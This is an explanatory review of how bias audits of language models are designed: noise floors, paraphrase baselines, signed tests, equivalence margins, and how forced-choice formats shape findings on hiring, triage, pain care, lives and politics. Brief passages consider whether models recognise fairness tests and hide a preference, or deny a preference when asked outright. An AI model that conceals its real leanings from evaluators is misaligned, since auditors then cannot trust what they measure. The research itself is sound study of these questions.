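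*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison on 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. It left out questions in which the patient's gender matters clinically. Swapping the gender changed the answer of an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 in 14.9% of cases. Rewording one sentence while keeping its meaning changed the answer in 14.1%, and the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.27). A 70-billion-parameter version changed its answer less often, in 7.4% of cases after the gender swap and 6.0% after the rewording, but this difference was significant (p = 0.04). Only the larger model therefore shows any sign of responding to gender in particular, although the smaller one would look twice as biased if judged by the gender swap alone.

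Nobody can edit a text so that only the gender changes. There are many ways to write that a patient is a woman, and each also changes the wording. If a case is borderline, almost any change of wording may change the model's answer.

### Running the same prompt again

The simplest way to measure a noise floor is to repeat a prompt word for word. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) did this with models acting as clinical agents, which assess a patient, order tests, prescribe drugs and document the visit. They ran their main model ten times on each of 16 invented cases and compared every run with every other. The model's decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons. In one case, where test results suggested heart damage, it recommended intensive care on one run but not on another.

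The floor was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care but 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. The prompt gave no criteria for such caution, so part of that 17.9% may reflect a vague question. Of the 96 combinations of case and decision, 75 came out the same on all ten runs, so all the instability came from the 21 contested ones. Across six models, the average floor ran from 2.5% to 23.7%, with no clear relation to the model's size or developer. An auditor therefore can't assume that a floor measured on one model or task applies to another.

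Setting the temperature to zero removed the disagreement in three of the four models that the researchers ran on their own computer. A model that they reached through a provider still disagreed with itself in 2.3% of comparisons. Taking the majority verdict of five runs lowered the main model's floor by 39%.

A model that almost always gives the same verdict when a prompt is repeated can still change its verdict when the prompt is reworded. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) studied models that choose the better of two answers. When they lowered the temperature of one Qwen model from one to zero, the chance that two runs of the same prompt would disagree fell from 35% to 0.6%, but the additional disagreement caused by rewording the prompt rose from 1.1 to 5.4 percentage points.

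Too few repeats can also make a model look more sensitive to wording than it is. As a check, Feng and colleagues labeled identical prompts as if they were different rewordings. With two runs per prompt, the usual calculation gave a wording effect of 4.1 points, all of it due to randomness. Their correction, which counts only agreement between separate runs, brought the estimate to about zero.

### What a flip rate can hide

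A model can be biased even if its flip rate is no higher than its noise floor. Suppose a model admits a patient to hospital on 60% of runs when the record describes a man, and on 70% when the same record describes a woman. Two runs on the man's record disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time, and two runs on the woman's record disagree 42% of the time. A run on the man's record and a run on the woman's disagree 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 46% of the time. This flip rate is lower than the noise floor for the man's record, even though the woman's chance of admission is ten percentage points higher.

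Bellibatlu and colleagues give the general relation for yes-or-no decisions:

flip rate = average of the two noise floors + (difference in probability)²

Here the flip rate is 45% + 1% = 46%. A ten-point bias adds only one point because the formula squares the difference.

A signed comparison recovers the full effect. In 1,000 such pairs, the model would admit only the woman in about 280 and only the man in about 180, a gap of 100 pairs, or ten points. McNemar's test gives 99² / 460 = 21.3, far above the 3.84 needed for significance. Random flips cancel, leaving the directional effect. Real effects in opposite directions also cancel, as they did across occupations in the Bocconi study.

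*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), an audit of emergency triage, shows how far the two measures can diverge. The researchers made a male and a female version of each of 9,346 records from a Boston hospital, with matching invented names. Five models rated the urgency of every version on a five-level scale, at temperature zero. The ratio in the table compares how often a flip rated the woman's urgency too low with how often it rated the man's too low. A ratio of 1 means this happened equally often to both. The last two columns give the results after the researchers removed name, age and gender, which should leave the two versions identical.

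| Model | Flip rate, gender shown | Woman-to-man ratio | Flip rate, details removed | Woman-to-man ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.9% | 1.00 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 0.5% | 1.22 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 4.8% | 0.99 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 13.5% | 0.93 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 63.5% | 0.99 |

DeepSeek flipped equally often with and without gender in the record. But when gender was included, its flips went against women more than twice as often as against men. It was the most clearly biased model in the group, and its flip rate alone would not have shown this. Nemotron flipped far more often, but almost equally against women and men, and it became even less stable when the demographic details were removed. Removing age also changes the medical case, so the right-hand columns are only an approximate floor for the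 original records.

Before running the models, Young and Matthews decided to attribute flip rates below 5% to chance and to treat rates above 15% as a sign of systematic bias. That rule would single out Nemotron, which has only a slight tendency to underrate men. A fixed threshold cannot work when models differ this much in how often their answers flip without any relevant change.

When the researchers re-ran 500 records through another provider, only 0.4% of Gemini's ratings changed, so its 11.7% flip rate was a response to the edit. The audit had no paraphrase control, so it cannot show how many of those flips any small edit would have caused.

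### A paraphrase of the same size

Yang and colleagues built their test around that control:

1. They make the edit they want to test, such as a gender swap, and calculate what share of the tokens it changes. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model reads.
2. Another model paraphrases the original text, changing the same share of tokens.
3. The model under test reads the original, the edited text and the paraphrase, and the researchers record the probability it assigns to each possible answer.
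4. They measure how far each edit moved these probabilities, and test whether the targeted edit moved them further than the paraphrase did.

The size of a paraphrase affects how often the answer changes. On one question about whether patients could manage at home, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of a model's answers, while those that changed 60% flipped 14%. A one-word gender swap would therefore look harmless if its flip rate were compared with that of a paraphrase that rewrote half the text.

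To measure movement, the researchers prefer Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) to the flip rate. For two sets of answer probabilities P and Q, with M as their average:

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q / M)

The sums run over the possible answers. The JSD is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%, the answer stays "yes" and the flip rate doesn't count the change, but the JSD is 0.02. A fall from 95% to 5% gives 0.71.

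Each case has one divergence for the targeted edit and one for the paraphrase. A paired t-test takes the difference within each case, averages these differences, and compares the average with the variation expected by chance. Pairing removes the effect of answers shifting more easily in some cases than in others. On MedQA, the smaller model's average divergence was 0.101 after the gender swap and 0.096 after the paraphrase.

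Like the flip rate, JSD ignores direction. A fall from 95% to 85% counts the same as a rise from 85% to 95%. When the researchers have a direction in mind, they fit a signed regression:

change in log-odds = β × d + remainder

Here *d* is +1 if the edit turned a man into a woman and −1 if it turned a woman into a man. β is the average shift toward or away from an answer when the person becomes a woman. Random reactions to wording average out in β. Any effect that all edits share also cancels out if the test has equally many swaps in each direction.

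The researchers then checked that the method could detect real effects without producing false ones. As a positive control, they swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?" Two Llama models changed their answers in 87% and 96% of cases, far more than after a paraphrase. As a negative control, they asked the same question after making the patient a year older. On the smaller model, only one of five measures reached significance, and it barely did (p = 0.046).

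These checks don't show how well JSD would detect a small effect that always goes against the same group. In the positive control, the model is told the patient's gender and then asked for it, so its answer should change almost every time the gender does. This control shows only that the method finds very large effects. The researchers also simulated weaker effects, but these varied randomly around zero.

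### Published findings under the new test

Yang and colleagues applied the method to several earlier claims of bias, including one from MedPerturb, a 2025 benchmark by Gourabathina and colleagues, who had reported that gender and writing style influenced models' treatment decisions more than those of human experts. The reanalysis used 100 patient descriptions and three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient should visit a clinic. It tested four edits (swapping gender, removing it, adding uncertain language, and adding colorful language) on two Llama models with five measures, for 120 tests in total. Five were significant after correction, all for colorful language on the smaller model and none for gender.

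This is good evidence that the original study lacked a necessary control, but weaker evidence that gender has no effect. With 100 cases, the tests could miss modest effects. On one question, the smaller model answered "yes" 99% of the time, which left little room to detect a difference. The paraphrases may also have changed the meaning. In the researchers' example, a patient's "somewhat intense" ache becomes "fairly intense", which a doctor might reasonably take as worse. If paraphrases change what a model ought to answer, the gender swap has to change more answers to stand out from them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their test conservative and that a null result does not prove there is no effect.

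They also compared each edit with simple re-runs. In this comparison, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model showed an effect, including the gender swap on two questions for the larger model. Twelve of the 14 failed the paraphrase test. Comparing with re-runs alone would therefore have supported many more claims, although part of the difference may come from the two tests using different statistics.

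In 2021, Logé and colleagues published Q-Pain, a dataset of questions about whether to give a patient pain medication. They found racial disparities in the answers of GPT-2, an early language model, mostly to the disadvantage of Asian men. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment and found significant differences in 5 of 28 comparisons between groups, again with Asian men worst off. In four of those five, a paraphrase that changed the text by the same amount also produced a significant shift. Yang and colleagues concluded that much of the apparent racial bias may be general sensitivity to wording.

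That conclusion is less secure than it sounds, because two effects can both be significant without being equal or having the same cause. The comparison should test whether the racial effect is larger or more consistent in direction. For GPT-2, a signed regression comparing Asian and white men found no significant effect relative to the paraphrase (p = 0.43) but a clear one relative to a version with an irrelevant sentence added (p < 0.001), so the result depends on the baseline. Two newer Qwen models showed no significant disadvantage for Black or Asian patients with either baseline.

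The dispute over DiscrimEval depends even more on direction. Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic published this benchmark in 2023 and reported discrimination by Claude 2.0 in decisions such as loans and job offers. Yang and colleagues ran 70 of its scenarios on two Llama models, comparing a 60-year-old white man with 14 profiles that differed from him in gender, race or age. The unadjusted effects were large. On the bigger model, changing race to Black raised the log-odds of a "yes" by 1.00 on average, enough to turn a 50% chance into 73%. But none of the 14 contrasts was significant against the paraphrase baseline.

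The figure of 1.00 is a signed average, while the tests that found nothing measure only how far the answers moved. Paraphrases might move individual decisions just as far, but up in some scenarios and down in others, so the average is near zero. A fair test would compare the average signed shift from changing race with the average signed shift from paraphrasing. Yang and colleagues report only non-directional tests here because, they say, their regression does not fit contrasts with a single reference person as naturally. Their result therefore shows that Llama's answers moved no further than after a paraphrase, but not whether they moved more consistently in one group's favor. The result also does not contradict the finding about Claude 2.0 because, as they point out, they tested different models.

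An experiment with occupational biographies shows why the signed test matters. Two Qwen models read 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses and had to name the profession. Changing the person in the biography to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, with a p-value far below one in a billion. For the larger model, the answer flipped only 0.7 percentage points more often than after a paraphrase, and the average JSD was only 0.005 higher. The shift is group-directed bias, but it rarely changed the answer in this task because the models were usually so sure of the profession.

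### Showing that a difference is small

The minimum detectable difference and the equivalence test show how large a bias a null result can rule out. A pain-management audit from November 2026 used both.

In the United States, clinicians treat pain less in patients from racial and ethnic minorities than in white patients. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested whether models do the same. In Study 1, four small models with downloadable weights judged six cases of acute pain. Each case had versions with a male and a female patient of each of four races, identified either by a label, such as "Black woman", or only by a name. The models rated the pain from 0 to 10 and chose a type of painkiller. Study 2 extended this to 17 models in 24 configurations, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and added the 50 Q-Pain cases.

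Study 2 compared each identity with a white man on the same case, for a total of 1,386 comparisons. None remained significant after a correction that limits the share of false positives across the whole study. Six remained significant after a correction within a single model, and in all six the model rated a Black patient's pain higher than the white man's or offered the Black patient an opioid more often.

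The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference that a study would probably find. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 0.05 level, it is:

2.80 × *s* / √*n*

where *s* is the standard deviation of the paired differences and *n* is the number of pairs. The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance threshold, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. In Study 1, one model had 30 pairs per identity and an *s* of about 0.23 for the decision to recommend a strong opioid, so it could detect a difference of about 12 percentage points. Halving that figure would take four times as many pairs.

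Even 12 points is optimistic, because the 30 pairs were five repeats of six cases, and repeats of one case tend to resemble each other. When Young and Matthews treated the case as the unit, the 95% intervals for opioid differences reached as far as −25 and +20 points. A model that recommended strong opioids to one group about 20 points less often could have gone undetected in Study 1. With six cases, no result could have been significant after correction for seven comparisons. Their test calculates how often randomly reversing the signs of the six case differences would give a result as extreme as the real one. There are only 64 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/64, or about 0.03, which is too high to remain significant after the correction.

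Unlike a standard significance test, an equivalence test presumes a meaningful difference until the data show otherwise. The auditor chooses a margin within which a difference would be too small to matter, and must show that the true difference lies inside it. The standard procedure uses two one-sided tests, which at the 0.05 level means checking that the whole 90% confidence interval falls within the margin. With a margin of 10 points, an interval from −2 to +3 passes, but one from −15 to +12 fails, even though it includes zero.

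Young and Matthews set the margin for pain ratings at one point, half the change that patients with chronic pain regard as important. All 574 differences in pain ratings counted as equivalent to zero under this margin. They concede that one point is generous for a comparison between groups, so they also tried narrower margins. Of the 238 differences on the Q-Pain cases, all still counted as equivalent to zero at half a point, and 237 did at a quarter of a point. A difference can meet this standard and still be statistically significant. One model rated Black women's pain 0.17 points higher than white men's, which was unlikely to be chance within that model but too small to matter to a patient.

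The opioid results in Study 2 were less precise. With a margin of ten percentage points, 9 of 238 differences in offering an opioid failed, as did 16 of 238 in offering the high dose. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on these cases offered the white man an opioid at least 95% of the time, which left little room to offer it to anyone else more often. In all 50 cases, the dataset's reference answer is to offer the drug, so the audit could not test whether a model withholds opioids correctly from one group and wrongly from another.

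Many models accept a seed, a number that fixes their random choices. This audit also shows that the effect of changing the identity should be compared with the floor only when the seed varies in both measurements. With explicit labels, one model changed its opioid decision in 17.9% of comparisons between re-runs with different seeds, which is the floor. When both the identity and the seed changed, the rate was 19.3%, slightly above the floor. When the identity changed but the seed stayed the same, the rate was only 5.7%, because the shared seed removed much of the randomness. Comparing that 5.7% with the floor would wrongly suggest that the model responds to identity less than to chance.

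The audit is strong evidence against a large racial or sex gap in these models' pain ratings, at least for short cases and one-line answers. It was exploratory, and the researchers wrote their hypotheses after seeing the results of Study 1. Answers differed far more between models than between patients. On the Q-Pain cases, the models recommended the high dose to the same white man in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model.

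### When typos push in one direction

Signed averages work best if harmless changes push answers both ways, but sometimes they don't. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, studied models that judge whether a text is biased. Each text answered a loaded question about two named people, such as which of them lacked stamina, and the model had to decide whether the text favored one person or neither. The researchers then added typing errors to about 30% of the words in 3,822 texts and had the models judge them again.

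The errors changed verdicts from "neither" to one of the sides much more often than the reverse. For Llama-3.1-8B, this happened 240 times, with only 2 changes in the other direction. The counts were 112 and 20 for Qwen3-8B, and 31 and 9 for Gemma-4-12B. Only GPT-5.4 was close to even, at 30 and 24. Llama had called 55% of the clean texts neutral, so a shortage of verdicts that could change to "neither" does not explain its imbalance. With typos, slang and missing punctuation combined, Llama showed the imbalance on 41 of the 42 questions, so a few odd questions did not cause it either. The researchers suggest that a neutral verdict requires understanding the whole text, while a fragment that is still readable can be enough to pick a side.

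Ryu and colleagues measured changes in verdicts. They did not check whether the original verdicts were right or whether the new ones matched a stereotype. The errors in the test text were artificial, and no human readers confirmed that the meaning had survived. Still, an auditor who uses a fragile judge on messy text will probably overcount bias. The overcount could differ between groups of writers, because sentence-ending particles such as "lah" and "yaar", from Singaporean and Indian English, disrupted the judges about as much as social-media slang did.

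## Rating, ranking and forced choice

An auditor also has to decide whether to ask the model to rate each candidate separately, rank several, or choose between two. The same model can look even-handed in one format and biased in another.

### Two résumés side by side

Rozado asked 22 language models to pick the better of two candidates for jobs in 70 professions. Language models had written the two résumés from similar instructions, so they differed but were close in quality. One had a man's name and the other a woman's, and each model judged the pair again with the names swapped. Over about 30,700 decisions, the models picked the woman 56.9% of the time. All 22 significantly favored women. Together they picked women more often in every profession, although the difference was not significant for carpenters.

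The models also picked whoever came first in the prompt 63.5% of the time. To keep this from distorting the gender result, Rozado used counterbalancing, which means using each arrangement equally often. The woman came first in half of the trials and the man in the other half, so first place helped both sexes equally. The two averages are enough to work out what happened in each arrangement:

| Listed first | Woman chosen | Man chosen |
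|---|---|---|
| Woman | 70% | 30% |
| Man | 43% | 57% |

An auditor who always listed the man first would have reported that these models prefer men, while always listing the woman first would have shown a 41-point preference for women, about three times the real gap of 14 points.

Counterbalancing cancels the average effect of position, but a very strong preference for first place can still hide a gender effect. If a model picks the first candidate in 99% of cases, the names can affect very few of its choices. A position effect may also reflect how closely matched the candidates are, since a model that has to choose between two equally good résumés might take the first.

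Labels can skew choices just as positions can. In another experiment, Rozado replaced every man's name with "Candidate A" and every woman's with "Candidate B". The models picked A 52.3% of the time, which looks like a slight preference for men, although nothing in the prompt revealed anyone's gender. When each label stood for men and women equally often, the apparent preference disappeared.

Rozado then had the models rate each résumé separately from 1 to 10. Women scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher, and no individual model showed a significant difference after correction. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the woman would score higher in about 52.5% of random pairs, well below 56.9%.

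Rozado's explanation is that comparing candidates brings out biases that remain hidden when a model judges candidates one at a time. Comparison may also turn a slight leaning into a decision. A model rating two candidates can give both an 8, but if it has to choose one, a small preference can decide every close case. *Who Gets the Kidney?*, a 2025 study of choices between patients, found a related tendency for models to settle more often on a single answer where people's answers divide.

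On either explanation, consistently breaking ties by name in favor of one sex is group-directed bias, which matters to an employer who uses a model to choose between finalists. But the 56.9% figure applies to candidates of nearly equal quality. Rozado did not test how far a name can make up for weaker qualifications.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found a similar difference with cover letters. They had GPT-4o rewrite letters to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, and asked five models to judge 600 pairs. The models' ratings clustered around neutral when they rated each letter alone, and were generally more spread out when they compared two letters directly. The average preference changed significantly between the two formats on three of the six cultural dimensions.

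### Choosing someone for a layoff

A model that picks women for jobs might favor women, or it might tend to name the woman whether being chosen helps or harms her. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, Rozado (2026) tested 20 models on 24 scenarios. In half, the person chosen gained something, such as a promotion, a mortgage or asylum. In the other half, the person chosen faced a loss, such as a layoff, an eviction or an arrest. Rozado again swapped the gender labels between two documents.

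The models chose the woman 56.4% of the time for good outcomes and 48.7% of the time for bad ones. A habit of naming women would, alone, have pushed both figures above 50%. A preference for women alone, equally strong in both settings, would have put the second figure near 43.6%. If both tendencies exist and their effects add, preference accounts for about 4 percentage points and habit for about 2.5. This estimate is rough because the two sets of scenarios also differ in subject.

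The effect of order changed in a similar way. The first-listed person received 57.2% of the good outcomes, but order had little or no effect on the bad ones. Ethnicity mattered much less than gender. When the documents stated ethnicity, white candidates received good outcomes slightly less often, and the difference disappeared when only names indicated it.

An audit limited to hiring or admissions would have missed the asymmetry. Checking for it requires only a second set of questions, in which being selected is bad for the person rather than good.

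### Testing the format itself

Martin Lukk reported in 2026 that changing the format can reverse a bias. Models favored minority applicants for charitable aid when they rated requests one at a time, but penalized some of them when they ranked requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (*The Audit Decides the Verdict*, 2026) tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage.

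The study used 12 invented profiles in each field and paired each profile with 40 names chosen to signal four racial or ethnic groups and two sexes. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated every profile from 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no decision on it, and ranked profiles in sets of four with ties allowed. The main result came from rankings in which the four profiles differed in quality as well as in name, which made the purpose less obvious. Each demographic group appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position.

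The researchers' primary test, chosen before they collected data, was whether the gap between Black and white job applicants differed between ratings and rankings. The estimated difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.17. They also planned 36 comparisons, covering Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants in three fields and three formats. None was significant after correction.

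The interval for the primary test is wide enough to contain a reversal as large as the one Lukk reported, so the null result needed more support. To see what their analysis could detect, Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial gaps of known size in the triage rankings:

| Planted gap | Estimated gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
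| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates follow the sizes of the planted gaps, but the analysis could distinguish only the two larger gaps from zero. The gaps in dispute are smaller than those two. Planting a gap in the rankings also tests only the statistics, not whether the prompt would bring out a bias that a model has.

An equivalence test gives better evidence. After seeing the first results, the researchers collected 3,000 more hiring rankings and combined them with the originals. The combined data ruled out a gap between Black and white applicants of more than 0.052 positions, which is less than the largest ranking gap in Lukk's study, 0.067. The samples for lending and triage were too small to rule out a gap of that size. In the hiring ratings, Black applicants had a small advantage of 0.047 points on the five-point scale. This was about half of what Lukk found and was not significant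 after correction.

Being listed first gave an advantage of 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic difference in the rankings. The estimates are too uncertain to show which effect is larger, but an arbitrary position in the prompt affected the rankings about as much as anything the names conveyed.

A subset of a counterbalanced design can still be unbalanced. When the researchers reworded the instructions for a subset of hiring profiles, the gap between Black and white applicants seemed to shift by 0.32 against Black applicants. This happened because Black names in that subset were on weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those with white names. Comparing the same applications reduced the shift to 0.01.

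### What a tie means

Vohra and Ravikiran also had the models rank four profiles that were identical except for names associated with different races. The models tied these profiles every time, and they also tied every set that differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood. The ties between names may therefore just reflect identical qualifications, rather than the models recognizing a test of bias and concealing a preference.

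The researchers could not separate the effect of identical profiles from the effect of a recognizable test, because the two always occurred together. When asked to explain in their own words what a request was for, the models described both versions, including the hobby version, as tests of fairness or bias 89% of the time.

Even this measure of recognition depended on the format. When the models chose from a list of possible purposes, they labeled 70% of the disguised rankings as fairness tests, along with 74% of similar rankings with no difference in race or sex. When they described the purpose in their own words, those figures fell to 2% and 5%, respectively. The models were apparently picking up an answer from the list that they rarely came up with themselves.

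Vohra and Ravikiran's audit always allowed ties, so we can't tell whether a strict ranking would have produced a gap. Allowing ties could be one reason they found no preference for women while Rozado did, although the two projects also used different models and profiles.

### Exchange rates between lives

The most prominent dispute over forced choice concerns the value of human lives. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives from the United States for one from Japan. They did not ask the model for this figure but derived it in four steps:

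1. They described two outcomes, such as saving a certain number of people from one country or another, and asked which the model would prefer. It could answer only "A" or "B".
2. They repeated the questions in both orders and recorded how often each outcome won.
3. They gave each outcome a utility, a number for how much the model values it. In their model, utility varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ². They chose the values that best explained the model's choices.
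4. For each country, they fitted a curve relating utility to the number of lives, and worked out how many lives from one country had the same utility as a given number from another.

The third step uses this formula, in which Φ is the cumulative normal distribution:

probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²))

The curve in the fourth step, for N lives, is:

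utility = a × ln(N) + b

The slope *a* measures how much the model responds to the number of people, and *b* measures how much it values that country's people regardless of number. If two countries have the same slope, the exchange rate between them is e raised to the power of (difference in *b*) / *a*.

Suppose a model prefers saving a Japanese group to an equally large American one 69% of the time. If the square root in the formula equals 1, this preference corresponds to a utility difference of 0.5. With a slope of 0.5, the exchange rate is e<sup>1</sup>, or about 2.7 American lives for one Japanese life. With a slope of 0.2, the same preference gives e<sup>2.5</sup>, or about 12. A large exchange rate can therefore come from a mild preference in a model that is not very sensitive to the number of lives saved.

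Mazeika and colleagues had good reasons for thinking the choices were not random. Among the largest models they tested, fewer than 1% of sampled triples contained a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. GPT-4o's utilities also stayed similar across seven languages, different option labels, typing errors and rephrased questions. However, all of these checks used forced choice.

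### Does forcing a choice invent a preference?

Khan and colleagues tested the effect of adding a neutral option. They asked GPT-4o to compare saving one person from one country with saving one person from another, for every pair of the 11 countries in the original result. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, the model again favored some countries over others. On a five-point scale with "no preference" as the midpoint, it chose "no preference" in every comparison.

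Khan and colleagues conclude that forcing a choice produced the apparent hierarchy. On this reading, the model has no view about whose life is worth more, and an arbitrary association determines its answer when it has to choose. The question is also ambiguous because it asks which "implied state of the world" the model prefers. The model may therefore be judging which piece of news is better, including what the news implies about how many people are ill. GPT-4o's gaps between countries shrink considerably when the prompt states explicitly that the people in the option it doesn't choose will die.

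On the opposite reading, the neutral option can mask a preference. Developers train models to avoid offensive answers, and "no preference" is the safe reply to a question about whose life matters more. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that GPT-4o may deny favoring one country's people if someone asks outright. On this view, Khan and colleagues replaced an indirect question with one that encouraged that denial.

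Forced choice can still register some indifference if each pair is shown in both orders. A model that always answers "A" picks each outcome once, so the two tie. The *AI Values Dashboard*, a later project from Mazeika's institute, the Center for AI Safety, records a tie when a model's pick changes with the order. GPT-4o's forced choices formed a stable ranking, so something other than position was influencing them, though possibly very weakly.

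The test by Khan and colleagues is also limited, because it compared one life with one life, and someone who values everybody equally would naturally answer "no preference". They acknowledge that they averaged ratings and did not calculate exchange rates. Unequal numbers would make a sharper test. Given a choice between five Americans and one Japanese person, a model that values all lives equally should save the five, while a model that values one Japanese life as much as ten American lives would save the one. Saving the one would conflict with valuing lives equally, whether or not the model was offered a neutral option.

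Research on other values gives each reading some support. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract, and then choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas where such values conflict. In the abstract comparisons, models allowed to answer "equal preference" or "depends" did so between 48.2% and 100% of the time. Many of the preferences that a forced format extracts are therefore weak or depend on context.

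But the preferences the models still stated agreed better with their forced choices in the dilemmas. For one large Llama model, the correlation between the two rankings rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Forced choices therefore reflect some real priorities along with many arbitrary ones. When Mahajan and colleagues also allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few firm choices remained to build a ranking.

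### Later exchange rates

In October 2025, the pseudonymous blogger arctotherium re-ran the released code on newer models, still with forced choices and mostly without letting the models reason first. GPT-4o's ranking of countries was not typical. *LLM Exchange Rates Updated* (arctotherium, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash valued the most favored nationality only 33% above the least favored, and that GPT-5 treated countries almost equally. The results for race and sex were more uniform. Most models valued white lives far below those of other groups, with GPT-5 putting them at about one-twentieth, and nearly all valued men's lives below women's. Grok 4 Fast valued lives almost equally across both race and sex.

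These figures also depended on the question. Gemini valued white lives far below the rest when the question was about saving people from terminal illness, and about half as much as the rest when it was about extra years of healthy life. When the question was about deaths, Gemini valued white lives more than Middle Eastern lives, though many answers to that version were unusable. GPT-5 treated countries equally on the question about deaths and races unequally on the one about illness, so the runs cannot show whether it treats race and nationality differently.

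A different test can change which group does worst. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) counted how often models decided for and against people of different groups in moral dilemmas. DeepSeek-V3.2 decided against Hispanic people 15.8 percentage points more often than for them, while the same gap for white people was 3.1 points. In arctotherium's run, the same model had valued white lives far below those of every other group.

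Other studies have tested whether preferences measured this way carry over to other tasks. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) collected more than 1.2 million pairwise choices from five models and varied the task in which the choice arose, such as writing a news article or a video script. The models' preferences shifted substantially from task to task. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to outcomes such as saving people of different religions or nationalities, then compared the quality of the models' work for causes they ranked high and low. In 8,400 blind comparisons, it found no sign that the models did better work for the causes they preferred.

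A preference shown in forced choices still matters when a real decision allows no tie, such as who receives a single donor organ. But the size of the gap, and sometimes its direction, changes with the question. Exchange rates move much closer to one to one when models can reason before they answer. The ten-to-one figure is best understood as a summary of GPT-4o's quick answers to one kind of question, and it is weak evidence of how the model would act if lives depended on its answer.

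The Center for AI Safety's dashboard ranks countries by which ones a model trusts or would like to see gain influence, rather than by whose lives it values more. The model must still choose, but it first gives a brief reason. The Center drops refusals from the scores, so if a model declines most comparisons, its ranking rests on the unusual cases in which it chose.

### Political questionnaires

A similar dispute had already arisen over ChatGPT's politics. In 2023, Fabio Motoki and colleagues had ChatGPT answer a political questionnaire, first without a role and then as a supporter of a particular side, and compared the answers. According to *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026), they found that ChatGPT systematically favored the US Democrats, Britain's Labour Party and the Brazilian politician Lula.

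The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that Motoki and colleagues had tested an older model instead of ChatGPT and made it pick from fixed answers. When Narayanan and Kapoor put such questions to ChatGPT, it often declined to give an opinion. The later objection about exchange rates is similar, because a format that doesn't let a model decline can't show how often it would.

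In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Paul Röttger and colleagues tested how forced choice affects models' answers. They used the Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire with 62 statements and four possible answers to each, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, with no neutral option. Models gave substantially different answers when they could respond freely. Their answers also depended on how the prompt forced them to choose and how it phrased the statements.

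Khan and colleagues later measured how large such effects can be. They gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, and either reversed the order of the answers or asked for an answer's full text instead of its number. These changes often moved the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries, measured as the standard deviation between the average answers of people in 15 countries (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

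Models have nevertheless continued to lean left in forced choices. Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between 150 proposals for US policy and compared their preferences with those of politicians, as simulated by another model. Most of the models clustered together, consistent with earlier reports of a left-leaning bias. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, the policies that models ranked highest included a $2 trillion Green New Deal and an end to mandatory minimum sentences for nonviolent offenses.

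Later models therefore lean in the same direction that Motoki and colleagues reported, at least when they have to take a side. Users ask models to draft speeches or explain policies more often than to fill in questionnaires, and mirrored requests from left and right test that use more directly.

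## What a name or dialect carries besides the group

Replacing "Greg Walsh" with "Jamal Washington" on a résumé changes the race that a reader is likely to infer, but names also suggest class, age, religion and country of birth, and some are more familiar than others. They differ in token count too, since a language model often reads a common first name as a single token and splits a rare one into several. An and Rudinger separated some of these properties in *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023) and found that a name's demographic associations and its number of tokens both affected models' answers to questions about social situations. One matched pair of names therefore can't show which property changed a model's verdict.

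### What people and models read into names

Researchers who audit employers usually assume that a name affects the response only through race. Bertrand and Mullainathan considered whether employers also inferred social class from the names, and reported little evidence of this in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* Butler and Homola also defended the assumption in *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names*, using an audit with many aliases and detailed public records.

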